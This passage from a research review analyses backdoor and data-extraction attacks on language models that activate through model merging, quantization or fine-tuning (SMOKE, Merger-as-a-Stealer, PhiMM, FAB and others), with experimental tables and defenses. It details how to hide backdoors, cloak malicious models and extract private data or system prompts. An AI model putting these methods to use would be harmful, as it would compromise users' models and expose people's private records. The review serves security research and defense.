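| 2 | 0% | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 95.0% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 24.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 7 | 92.5% | 93.3% | 0% |

At a coefficient of 1, the triggered rate hardly changes, but with seven models, the merged model also answers almost all harmful requests without the trigger. Adding the trigger produces just one more harmful answer in 120. Any basic safety test would catch this loss of refusals. The researchers suspect that the task vectors interfere with one another when so many are added at full strength. They did not test the six honest models without the malicious one, so its contribution is unknown.

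Averaging dilutes the supplied model's contribution, which is why the attack seemed unlikely at first. The backdoor survives in an average of three models (a coefficient of 0.33 each) but mostly disappears in an average of four (0.25 each). With a single partner, it still worked 91.7% of the time at a coefficient of 0.4, the lowest value in that experiment. These results suggest a threshold between 0.25 and 0.33, although the number of partners also changes between those two points. TrojanMerge began to work at a similar coefficient, about 0.3 for each of its two models.

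How exposed people are therefore depends on how they merge models. Chen and colleagues defend a coefficient of 1 by arguing that developers often merge gradually, adding each new specialist to the model they already have. That is plausible for one or two additions, but adding many models at full strength tends to damage their skills, so careful developers would lower the coefficients. But if Li and colleagues are right that most merges combine only two models, even plain averaging would leave most merges above the threshold.

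### One-sided and multi-sided attacks compared

An attacker who supplies only one model has to prepare it for many possible partners, but that single upload can then compromise any merge in which its coefficient is large enough. The attacker doesn't have to promote a matched pair of models or publish a merge recipe, and replacing one honest partner with another should make little difference.

An attack could already succeed without knowledge of the partners. In the BadMerging study of image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues designed their trigger using the original pretrained model in place of the unknown honest merge, and the trigger still worked on the final merged model. But SMOKE must also keep its backdoor dormant in the uploaded model.

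Dormancy is easier to achieve if the attacker knows the honest partner exactly. In *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attack a step used to combine models from different families. These models have different vocabularies of tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. Each model stores a vector for every token. To copy a token from a donor model to a base model, a common method expresses the token's donor vector as a combination of the donor's vectors for tokens that both models share. It then applies the same coefficients to the base model's vectors for those shared tokens.

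Suppose that two shared tokens have the values 1 and 1 in the donor, but 3 and 1 in the base model. A new token with the coefficients 1 and −1 then has the value 0 in the donor and 2 in the base. The attacker chooses coefficients that make the new token inert in the donor but likely to appear in almost anything the base model writes. The token might be an insult, or a marker that cuts the response short. Liu and colleagues need to change only the donor's vocabulary and the matching vectors, but they need the intended base model's weights to do it. Their attack needs no trigger, so whoever combined the models should notice the problem quickly.

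The table compares what each attack demands.

| Attack | What the victim must use | What the attacker must know about honest models | Harmless before combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MergeBackdoor | all the attacker's models | the shared base model | yes, in tests |
| TrojanMerge | both of the attacker's models, in similar proportions | the shared base model | only partly |
| SMOKE | one model, with a large enough coefficient | the shared base model | yes, in tests |
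| RogueMerge | one model | the shared base model | not required |
| Vocabulary attack | one donor model | the weights of the honest base model | yes, in tests |

SMOKE's one-sided backdoor is designed to activate when merged with almost any partner, so a platform can activate it by merging the upload with an honest model it already has. Two detectors that missed the backdoor in the uploaded models found it in the merged ones. The same test would probably reveal nothing about one model from a multi-sided MergeBackdoor pair, because the platform would have to guess which other upload completes the pair.

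## How can merging extract private data from an aligned model?

A merge can expose private data if one model has memorized the data and another has learned to answer questions about it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer records, then trains it to refuse requests for anyone's personal details. An attacker contributes a model that has never seen the records but answers such requests. The merged model may then retain the records and reveal them when asked. The attacker needs only one model because an honest participant supplies the one that memorized the records.

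Merging needs no training data, so it particularly suits organizations that can't share theirs, as *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) explains. Hospitals, for example, could combine their models without exchanging patient records. But the models' weights are learned from those records and can still leak them.

Refusal training can leave memorized data in place and merely stop the model from writing it out. Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, describe the victim's model as the base model W₀ plus two changes: D, from fine-tuning on private data, and R, from later training to refuse. If A is the attacker's task vector, the merged model has the weights

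W = W₀ + λᵥ(D + R) + λₐA

where λᵥ and λₐ are the victim's and the attacker's merging coefficients. The attack succeeds if enough of D remains for the model to recall the data and A outweighs R. Raising λᵥ helps the attacker with the recall but also strengthens the refusals.

A can outweigh R even with a small coefficient because a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. Refusals usually begin in the first few words. If the model starts a cooperative answer instead, the memorized detail is often the most likely continuation, so the attacker's model only has to change how the answer begins.

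### Merger-as-a-Stealer teaches only the start of the answer

Lu and colleagues assume that a trusted third party collects models from several participants, merges them and lets everyone query the result without seeing the weights. (The "merger" in the paper's title is a participant, not whoever runs the merge.) The attacker is one participant who wants personally identifiable information (PII), such as a named person's address or telephone number. The attacker knows the base model, the targets' names and that the victim's training data includes the targets' details. The attacker cannot access that data or the victim's model.

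The attack has two stages:

- Before the merge, the attacker trains a model on questions about the targets. Each question comes with only the opening of a cooperative answer, which breaks off where the private detail would appear. The attacker can therefore prepare the model without knowing any of the details.
- After the merge, the attacker asks the merged model for the details directly.

The researchers tested this on five chat models. Each experiment used 200 people and their email addresses, taken either from the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron or from LeakPII, the researchers' own dataset of invented people. They first fine-tuned each victim model until it had memorized the addresses. They then trained it to refuse, using either DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, or KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

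The researchers merged the models using Task Arithmetic and Slerp, with a coefficient of 0.2 for the attacker's model and 0.8 for the victim's. Slerp moves along an arc between two models' weights instead of a straight line. The table shows the percentage of email addresses each model output exactly, with DPO results before the slash and KTO results after it.

| Victim model | Enron, alone | Enron, Slerp | Enron, Task Arithmetic | LeakPII, alone | LeakPII, Slerp | LeakPII, Task Arithmetic |
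|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0 / 0 | 76.0 / 70.0 | 75.5 / 69.0 | 0 / 0 | 17.5 / 27.0 | 20.5 / 39.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0 / 0 | 76.0 / 65.0 | 76.0 / 46.0 | 0 / 0 | 35.0 / 67.0 | 36.5 / 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 0 / 0 | 76.0 / 41.5 | 76.0 / 41.5 | 0 / 0 | 59.0 / 34.0 | 32.5 / 30.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0 / 0 | 76.0 / 54.0 | 75.5 / 54.0 | 0 / 0 | 12.5 / 32.0 | 12.5 / 44.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 / 2.5 | 76.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 70.0 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 88.5 / 68.0 | 88.5 / 68.0 |

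The leak appeared in every combination. The paper gives no rate for the malicious model alone, which matters more for Enron than for LeakPII. Enron's emails have been public for two decades, so a base model's training data may have included some of the addresses, and many business addresses can be guessed from a person's name. The malicious model might therefore have produced some of them without being merged with the victim model. LeakPII addresses are harder to guess because each contains random digits, which probably also explains why most of the LeakPII rates are lower.

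The DPO results on Enron are oddly uniform. Five quite different models each scored either 75.5% or 76.0%, which is 151 or 152 of the 200 addresses, and they are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. Perhaps the scoring method or the data made the remaining addresses impossible to match, but the paper does not discuss this. The text also gives a rate above 88% for KTO on Enron, but the paper's table shows no KTO result on Enron above 70%.

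The best evidence that private data passes through the merge is that the merged Llama 2 model reproduced 74.0% of the invented people's Bitcoin addresses exactly. Each address is a string of about 30 or more random letters and digits, which no model could guess, so the addresses must have come from data the victim model had memorized.

The attacker does not need to know the targets' names in advance. In a second version of the test, the researchers trained the malicious model on 200 other invented people.

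| Detail recovered from merged Llama 2 13B | Attacker trained on the targets' names | Attacker trained on other names |
|---|---|---|
| Postal address | 73.5% | 70.5% |
| Bitcoin address | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| Telephone number | 61.5% | 52.5% |
| Social security number | 38.5% | 29.5% |
| Email address | 17.0% | 36.0% |

Four of the five rates fell, but none drastically, and the rate for email addresses doubled for no obvious reason. An attacker could therefore choose the targets after the merge.

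### The memory is easier to lose than the refusal

The attack needs the victim's model to keep most of the weight. Lu and colleagues varied the coefficients on Qwen1.5 14B with LeakPII data.

| Victim's coefficient | Attacker's coefficient | Postal address | Bitcoin address | Email | Telephone | Social security number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
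| 0.80 | 0.20 | 47.5% | 33.5% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 65.0% | 16.5% | 53.5% | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 55.0% | 2.0% | 36.0% | 8.5% | 35.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 49.5% | 0% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 22.0% |

The share of Bitcoin addresses that the merged model recovers falls as the victim's coefficient decreases, from at least a quarter at 0.80 to almost none at 0.70. The model still recovers postal addresses at 0.70, and it recovers more of them if the attacker's coefficient is raised while the victim's stays fixed.

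Long random strings are probably so fragile because the model has to get every character right. A model with a 99% chance of getting each character right reproduces a 30-character string correctly 74% of the time. At 95% per character, it succeeds only 21% of the time. Real models write in chunks of several characters, but the same logic applies. Slightly weakening the victim's memory can therefore cause errors in a Bitcoin address, while a street and city from a short list are easier to recall.

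Lu and colleagues report that the merged model starts inventing details when the attacker's coefficient exceeds 0.4, and refuses when it is below 0.05. A plain average of two models gives each a coefficient of 0.5, which is above this range. In an equal merge of five hospitals' models, each would count for 0.2, far less than the victim's share in any of these tests. The attack would probably fail there, although adding every task vector at full strength, as in SMOKE's main tests, might preserve the victim's memory. The researchers did not test that. Their merges with a third participant are weak evidence on this, because the third model was the base model, whose task vector is zero.

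An attacker can avoid this difficulty by stealing something that is not in the weights, such as the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before a user's message. In RogueMerge's tests of system prompt extraction, Zhang and colleagues obtained exact-match scores of 91 and 93.5 on two sets of prompts. The merged model always receives the system prompt as part of its input, so the attacker only has to make the model repeat it.

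### PhiMM fills in the blanks of private text

*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the PhiMM attack. Its hypothetical victim has fine-tuned a model on private text and wants to add a skill such as mathematics. The victim downloads the attacker's model, which looks like a mathematics specialist, merges it with their own and puts the result online as a chatbot. The attacker then queries the chatbot.

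One aim is data extraction, which means recovering private details from a model's training data. The attacker gives the chatbot a passage from that data with the names, dates or places blanked out, and a "phishing instruction" to restore them. The attacker must therefore already have the rest of the passage, which is much more than a name. An attacker could get it if someone publishes court judgments or medical reports with the identifying details removed and also trains a model on the originals.

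To prepare the model, the attacker fine-tunes it on similar private text, then teaches it to restore details blanked out of that text when it receives the phishing instruction. The training also includes what Guo and colleagues call recollection, in which the model writes out the whole original passage before picking out the missing details. Recollection is based on work on language models that reason before answering. It raised the average extraction rate only from 13.4% to 14.9%, but helped more with the other kind of leak described below.

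The last step is cloaking, in which the attacker trains the model on mathematics, medicine or programming so that it has a real skill to offer. Training on the new skill alone would make the model gradually forget the phishing instruction, so the attacker minimizes a mixture of two losses,

L = αP + (1 − α)C

where P is the loss on phishing, C is the loss on the useful skill, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

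The researchers tested four small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B) on Enron emails, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR), and AI4Privacy, a dataset of texts with labeled personal details. They gave half of each dataset to the victim and half to the attacker, then merged the two models, weighting them equally.

They also tried two older extraction methods for comparison. In a prefix attack, the attacker gives the model the text that precedes a private detail and lets it continue. In a prompt attack, the attacker asks the model to fill in the blank, without any special training for the task. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

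| Training data | Method | Victim's model alone | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | prefix | 11.0–20.3% | 7.3–10.9% |
| Enron | prompt | 1.7–3.5% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Enron | phishing instruction | 1.8–3.4% | 20.3–32.0% |
| ECHR | prefix | 7.4–15.3% | 4.2–6.7% |
| ECHR | prompt | 0.6–2.0% | 2.1–4.4% |
| ECHR | phishing instruction | 1.3–2.1% | 11.3–17.1% |
| AI4Privacy | prefix | 2.4–7.5% | 1.2–2.0% |
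| AI4Privacy | prompt | 2.7–4.2% | 1.8–4.3% |
| AI4Privacy | phishing instruction | 1.7–3.5% | 4.7–7.6% |

The phishing instruction's average success rate across the twelve combinations of model and data rose from 2.3% before merging to 15.0% after. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 3.9%, which doesn't match these results. But an attacker who could query the victim's model before the merge would not use an instruction that the model had never learned to follow. The most successful of the three methods in each case already averaged 10.1% before merging, so the merge added about five percentage points. Most of the gain was on Enron. On AI4Privacy, Gemma leaked 7.5% before the merge and 7.6% after.

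Guo and colleagues also describe no training that taught the victim models to refuse requests for private details, so PhiMM is weak evidence about aligned models. The attacker's model seems to contribute the skill of restoring blanked-out text on command more than a willingness to answer.

Adding honest models to the merge reduces the leak. On Enron, the rate for Llama fell from 27.4% to 16.5% when a mathematics model was added, to 11.4% with a coding model too, and to 8.7% with a medical model as the third addition. The other three models followed the same pattern. With at least two honest specialists in the merge, the phishing instruction recovered less from every model than the prefix attack had before merging. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution of the attacker's task vector, but the added models dilute the victim's memory just as much.

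### Finding out whether a text was in the training data

PhiMM's other aim is membership inference, working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The answer can be private even if the attacker already has the text. As *Leak It* (2026) points out, if a model was trained only on data from people with a certain disease, showing that someone's record was included reveals that the person has it.

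Guo and colleagues trained separate phishing models for this task, in which the attacker shows the merged chatbot a text and asks whether it was in the training data. They scored the answers by AUC, the area under a curve that compares correct detections with false alarms. For yes-or-no answers, AUC is the average of the share of training texts correctly identified and the share of other texts correctly identified, so guessing scores 50%.

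The average AUC across the four models and three new collections of news and encyclopedia text rose from 50.2% before the merge to 67.4% after it. After the merge, Llama's AUC ranged from 74.4% to 79.6%, while Qwen's was at most 59.1% and on one collection fell from 60.1% to 55.8%.

The score before merging was about 50%, but the victim's models often didn't answer the question at all. On the news collection XSum, 2,484 of Llama's responses contained neither of the two possible answers before the merge, while every response contained one afterwards. An established method called LiRA, which compares the probabilities that the victim's model and a reference model assign to a text, scored between 73.9% and 78.2% before the merge and almost the same after it. The victim's models therefore already leaked the information, but LiRA needs their internal probabilities to detect it. Merging in the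 phishing model made part of that information available to someone who could only read the chatbot's replies.

AUC figures for membership attacks can be misleading. *Leak It* describes earlier work on eight benchmarks in which classifiers that never queried the model beat the best membership attacks, because the members and non-members differed in wording or date. Guo and colleagues drew both groups at random from the same collections, which should avoid the worst of this problem.

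### Would the attacker's model pass inspection?

A strict test of whether these attacks depend on merging must compare the attacked merge with the victim's model alone, the attacker's model alone, and a merge of the victim's model with an honest partner's. Neither study reports all three comparisons.

| | Merger-as-a-Stealer | PhiMM, data extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the merge | a trusted third party | the victim |
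| What the attacker needs for a query | a name | the text around the missing details |
| Victim trained to refuse | yes | no such training described |
| Leak from the victim's model alone | 0–3.5% | 1.3–3.5% with the phishing instruction, up to 20.3% with a prefix attack |
| Leak from the attacker's model alone | not reported | not reported |
| Leak from a merge with an honest partner | not reported | 0.7–3.8% |
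| Leak from the attacked merge | 12.5–88.5% | 4.7–32.0% |

Merger-as-a-Stealer lacks an important comparison with a merge that uses a benign model. Merging scales down the refusal training along with everything else, so a benign model merged with the same coefficient might have caused part of the leak. PhiMM includes this comparison, and merging with benign specialist models left the extraction rate about the same.

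The evidence for PhiMM lacks a test of the attacker's model alone. That model trained on the other half of the same collection, and the same people appear in many Enron emails, so it may have already learned some of the victim's missing details. Other missing details can be guessed. The phishing instruction did best on places in the Enron and ECHR texts, and on gender in AI4Privacy. In one sample response, the merged model fills in "Russian" as the nationality of the forces that captured the Chechen village of Alkhan-Kala, which a well-read person could do without seeing the document. It also supplies an exact date, which would be much harder to guess.

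Before the merge, an inspector can detect that the attacker's model answers requests for private data, even if it holds none of the victim's data. Merger-as-a-Stealer uses no trigger, and its malicious model worked after training on people other than the targets. The model must therefore comply with requests about names outside its training data, so an inspector could ask for the address of an invented person and check whether it gives one. But the address would be made up, and the inspector might dismiss it as an ordinary error. A test that contained only requests for dangerous help might miss the problem.

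Lu and colleagues argue that testing the merged model's skills would not expose the attack either. They built malicious versions of three public specialists based on Llama 2 13B and merged each with an aligned victim model, this time with a coefficient of 0.4 for the attacker. With Slerp, the results were:

| Specialist imitated | Email addresses recovered | Skill of the original specialist | Skill of the merged model |
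|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 27.0% | 23.8% on HumanEval | 20.1% |
| WizardMath | 46.0% | 64.2% on GSM8K | 44.8% |
| WizardLM | 63.0% | 12.7% on AlpacaEval | 5.1% |

HumanEval tests coding, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions. The paper's argument holds for the coding model, which leaked the least. But someone who wanted WizardLM's abilities would notice that more than half of its score was lost, and its HumanEval result also fell, from 36.6% to 6.1%. Some of this loss would probably occur in a non-malicious merge too.

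PhiMM's cloaking is more convincing. Merging Llama's private models with a cloaked phishing model gave average scores of 44.8% in mathematics, 48.3% in medicine and 44.7% in coding, compared with 50.3%, 49.0% and 43.1% for merges with benign specialist models. A victim who tested only the new skill would therefore have little reason for suspicion, even though the extraction rate was 15.4% with the cloaked model and 2.7% with the benign ones.

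The phishing instruction also works rather like a trigger. An inspector who knew it and had a passage from the attacker's training text should find that the uploaded model fills in blanks in that passage, because it was trained to. In this respect PhiMM is closer to a merge-surviving backdoor than to a strictly merge-conditioned attack, because the uploaded model already has the phishing behavior and merging exposes someone else's data to it.

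Merged models begin the recalled passage with a distinctive marker, which Guo and colleagues suggest an attacker could use to find chatbots that contain the phishing model. On the Enron data, Llama produced the marker in 128 responses before the merge and 14,186 after it. A defender who obtained the instruction could run the same check. However, Phi-3.5-mini produced the marker 4,642 times before any merge, presumably because the instruction asks for that format, so the marker alone does not prove that a chatbot contains the phishing model.

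### Planted data and real data

High extraction rates in these experiments do not mean that a merge would reveal a similar share of an organization's real records, because Lu and colleagues deliberately made their victim models memorize the details. For email addresses, they wrote ten versions of a question, each answered with the correct address, and trained the victim on them repeatedly. They then used the same ten questions to teach the victim to refuse and the attacker's model to cooperate.

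This design shows that refusal training can hide memorized data without erasing it. The DPO training used the true address as the answer to avoid, yet the merged models could still produce it. But a real address is more likely to appear once or twice in the middle of a document than in ten direct questions and answers. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which most methods recovered fewer than 10% of email addresses with a single query. Much of the difference between that rate and 76% may come from how thoroughly the victim models had learned the data, not from the merge.

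The refusals may also be unrealistic. A model trained to refuse ten particular questions could be easier to make comply than one trained on many kinds of privacy request.

Guo and colleagues' setup is closer to ordinary fine-tuning because they trained the victim models on whole emails and judgments. Their extraction rates are also lower, but their models are smaller and their task is different. In their tests, extraction improved as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, so results from small models may understate the risk for larger ones.

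A persistent attacker could also do better than the PhiMM figures suggest, since Guo and colleagues always took the model's single most likely answer. *Leak It* counts a text as extracted if at least one of n sampled answers reproduces it. If each answer independently has a chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for p = 5% and 20 answers is 64%. The attacker still has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. That is easy for a telephone number that someone can dial, and harder for a name in a court judgment.

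### What changes if the attacker runs the merge?

An attacker who had the victim's weights could run the merge privately, try many coefficients and keep the best result. The attacker would not need to disguise the malicious model, because nobody else would see it. The same attacker could also skip merging and, for example, fine-tune the refusals away or use a prefix attack. An organization that publishes a model trained on private records therefore cannot rely on refusals to protect those records, even if nobody merges the model.

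Merging matters most as a way to steal data when the victim's weights are secret. In Merger-as-a-Stealer, a third party keeps every participant's weights hidden and offers only query access, which is all the attack requires. However, the attacker has to join the group, whose members may know one another. In PhiMM, the attacker can be a stranger but has to wait for the owner of a private model to choose the attacker's uploaded model, merge it, and open the merged model to the public.

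Merging cannot add information about the private data beyond what the victim's weights already contain. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* combines this fact with differential privacy, a way of training with added noise that limits how much any single example can influence the model. If the victim trains this way, the limit still applies after a merge, whatever the attacker contributes. However, models trained with this noise merge less successfully.

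The limit also applies to each example rather than each person. In the simplest version of the definition, a guarantee of strength ε means that including or leaving out one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For a person who appears in ten examples, the factor can be as large as e^(10ε). With ε = 1, that is about 22,000 instead of 2.7, which gives the person almost no protection. To provide the intended protection, an organization would have to treat all its records about the same person as one example.

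## How do merge-conditioned attacks compare with backdoors activated by quantization or fine-tuning?

Merging is one of several routine operations that can activate dormant behavior in a downloaded model. Researchers have built similar attacks around quantization, fine-tuning, pruning and distillation. In each case, the attacker uploads a model that behaves well until the user performs the operation. The attacks differ mainly in how well the attacker, or anyone testing the upload, can predict how the operation will change the weights.

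### Hiding a harmful model in the rounding

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a limited number of values, so the model takes up less memory and often runs faster. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, and a 4-bit weight can take 16. Over the same range, the 4-bit values are 17 times as far apart.

Rounding erases small differences between weights. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of rounding to whole numbers, where 10.8 and 11.2 both become 11. Every other number between 10.5 and 11.5 also becomes 11, so an attacker who wants the quantized weight to be 11 can upload any weight in that interval.

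Suppose a model has three weights and is harmful if they add up to more than 32. The attacker first trains a harmful model whose weights are all 11, for a total of 33. The attacker then lowers each weight to 10.6 and uploads the result, which is harmless because its total is 31.8. When the user rounds the weights, each becomes 11 again and the total returns to 33.

In a real network, the attacker makes the second change by training the model to behave well. Whenever an update pushes a weight out of its interval, the training procedure moves it back to the nearest point inside. This technique is called projected gradient descent. It ensures that the repaired model still rounds to the harmful one, as long as the attacker also keeps the spacing of the rounded values the same. (Many quantization methods calculate the spacing from the largest weights, so the attacker has to leave those alone.)

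The repair fails if the intervals are too narrow. In the example, three weights of at least 10.5 add up to at least 31.5, so the attacker could not disguise a model that became harmful at 31. Coarser rounding widens the intervals, so the attacker can adjust the weights more.

### Quantization attacks since 2021

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021), an early version of this attack, trained an image classifier to ignore a trigger at full precision and respond to it after quantization. MergeBackdoor later used the same idea with a simulated merge in place of quantization. The table shows the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label.

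| Dataset | Classifier | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

A classifier with no backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 because the dataset has ten equally common classes. Two of the three CIFAR-10 models therefore looked clean at full precision. The third, VGG16, did not, and its backdoor stayed mostly inactive at 8 bits. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ResNet18 backdoor was also partly visible before quantization.

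The attacker does not need to know exactly how the user will quantize the model. Hong and colleagues trained one attack for several precisions at once. They also tested a backdoored ResNet18 against methods designed to reduce rounding errors. With two of these methods, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time at 8 bits and just over 70% at 4 bits. A third method cut the rate to about 25%, but only when it also clipped extreme values inside the network. An attack prepared for rounding with a single scale per layer failed when users gave each channel in the layer its own scale, but an attack prepared for separate scales worked in both cases.

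Ma and colleagues found that training for both goals at once was unstable, so they first planted the backdoor and then removed its effect at full precision. After ordinary 8-bit quantization with either of two commercial tools, the attack success rate was close to 100%. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the full-precision models, and two of the four also missed the backdoor in the quantized ones. The team behind one of the tools, Google's TensorFlow Lite, confirmed that adjusting the software would not fix the problem because the weakness is in post-training quantization generally.

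Egashira, Vero and colleagues extended these attacks to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) describes the attacks as making a quantized model write insecure code, insert the attacker's content into its answers, or refuse harmless requests. Quantization alone activates the behavior, so the input needs no trigger. In 2025, Egashira and colleagues published an attack on GGUF, a file format that many people use to run language models on their own computers.

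Newer attacks called QURA and LLMQuA tamper with the quantization software instead of the model. A clean model can then acquire malicious behavior when a user quantizes it. Checking the uploaded model cannot reveal the attack, because that model contains nothing malicious.

Quantization attacks can also involve averaging. Hong and colleagues simulated federated learning, in which a server repeatedly combines updates from many participants into one shared model. Five malicious participants out of 100 raised the backdoor's success rate in the 4-bit version of the shared model from 20% to 81%, while the rate at full precision stayed below 20%. An organization that combines models from several sources and then quantizes the result may therefore need to test the model after each step.

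### Defenses that disturb the rounding

Some defenses change how the weights are rounded or correct the resulting changes inside the network. Yang and colleagues propose a defense called QVec, which borrows the arithmetic of merging. They treat the change caused by quantization as a task vector,

δ = Q(W) − W

where W holds the uploaded weights and Q(W) the quantized ones. The defender subtracts a multiple of this vector and then quantizes the result:

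W′ = W − αδ

In the example with three weights, each uploaded weight is 10.6 and rounds to 11, so δ is 0.4. With α = 0.5, the corrected weight is 10.4, which rounds to 10. The quantized total falls from 33 to 30, and the model is harmless. If α is below 0.25, the corrected weight stays above 10.5 and the defense has no effect.

The correction mainly affects weights near the edges of their intervals, and an attacker's repair is likely to leave many weights there. But benign models also have weights near the edges. If a benign model's weights are spread evenly within their intervals, α = 0.5 makes a third of them round the wrong way. The defender therefore has to look for a value of α that disables the backdoor without damaging the model's accuracy.

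Yang and colleagues report that QVec reduced attack success to near zero on image classifiers while keeping accuracy high, and that it also suppressed the language-model attacks. However, among the values of α that preserve accuracy, they choose the one with the lowest attack success rate, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure. The defender can still rule out values that damage the model, but cannot tell which of the remaining values works best without attack examples.

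Adding random noise before quantization is simpler, but the evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues recommend it, and in the three-weight example a small random change could easily push 10.6 below 10.5. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time after they added noise about as large as the rounding errors, possibly because they had trained their attack for several precisions and it did not rely on every weight rounding to one exact value.

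Fine-tuning the whole model removed Hong and colleagues' backdoor. Retraining only the last layer did not stop another of their attacks, which sharply reduces a classifier's accuracy when someone quantizes it. The retrained classifier was about 74% accurate at full precision and 20% to 24% accurate after quantization. Fine-tuning every downloaded model as a precaution could itself trigger malicious behavior, because some attacks use fine-tuning as the activation step.

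### FAB rehearses the user's fine-tuning

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors). The attacker uploads a language model that behaves normally, and a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. The fine-tuned model then shows behavior that is absent from both the uploaded model and the data.

The attacker cannot calculate the result in advance, as with rounding, because it depends on the user's data and training choices. FAB's training therefore includes a rehearsal. Let F(W) be the weights after a short simulated fine-tune, and let ε be random noise. Let B be a loss that is small when the model answers like a benign one, and H a loss that is small when it shows the attacker's behavior. In simplified form, the attacker minimizes

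B(W) + H(F(W)) + H(W + ε)

The first term keeps the uploaded model well behaved. The second makes the malicious behavior appear after the simulated fine-tune, and the third makes it appear after a random change to the weights. SMOKE's simulated merges serve much the same purpose as the second term.

To reduce the second term, the attacker needs to know how a change to the uploaded weights would alter the fine-tuned ones. Calculating this exactly would take a lot of compute, so FAB uses a rough approximation in which changing an uploaded weight changes the fine-tuned weight by the same amount. The attack works with this approximation.

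In tests on a small Llama model, the attack failed when training used noise without the rehearsal. It worked with the rehearsal alone, and adding noise roughly doubled or tripled the success rate, depending on the user's data.

The researchers tried three target behaviors: inserting a brand name into answers, answering dangerous requests, and refusing harmless ones. The table gives the share of answers that showed each behavior before and after fine-tuning on four kinds of data. Phi-2 is a small language model from Microsoft.

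| Behavior and model | Before | General instructions | Coding | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Brand name, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Dangerous answers, Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| The same model without the attack | 13.9% | 10.6% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
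| Dangerous answers, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| The same model without the attack | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Needless refusals, Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | not tested |
| Needless refusals, Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | not tested |

The attack on safety training was the most consistent. It raised the rate of dangerous answers by 41 to 73 percentage points compared with an unattacked model given the same fine-tuning. This baseline is needed because fine-tuning often weakens refusals even without an attack. For example, training the unattacked larger Llama model on harmless coding data raised its rate from 4.4% to 42.7%.

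The other two behaviors depended more on the user's data. General instruction data counteracts both because it teaches a model to answer questions directly, without advertisements or excuses. Refusal rates were higher after fine-tuning on mathematics, which Gloaguen and colleagues attribute to mathematics data conflicting less with these behaviors.

Some of the attacked models became less capable. The larger Llama model's score on a coding test fell from 56.7% to 42.7%. But the researchers also made a version that was six percentage points better than the base model at tasks in Galician, a language most models handle poorly, and people could download a model like this for that ability. After fine-tuning, its attack success rate reached 92.3%.

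### How robust is FAB?

Gloaguen and colleagues' results don't support their description of FAB as strongly robust to the user's choices. They tested the brand-name attack on the smaller Llama model with nine alternatives to the user's default fine-tuning settings, each changing one part of the setup, and tried each on coding, mathematics and medical data. The brand name appeared in more than 10% of answers in only 6 of the 27 cases.

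Training for five times as long weakened the attack but did not remove it. Other ordinary training choices had a larger effect. When the user trained an adapter instead of the whole model, the attack's success rate was 0.2% to 8.8%, compared with 12.7% to 43.6% under the default settings. Many of the low rates are still well above the near-zero rate of an unattacked model, and an attacker who reaches thousands of users may tolerate frequent failures. These results cover only the advertising attack, so it is unclear whether the attack on refusals is equally sensitive to these choices.

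Attackers do not have to guess which dataset the user will fine-tune on. FAB worked best when the attacker simulated fine-tuning on general instruction data. When the simulation used coding, mathematics or medical data, the attack was weakest against users who fine-tuned on that same dataset.

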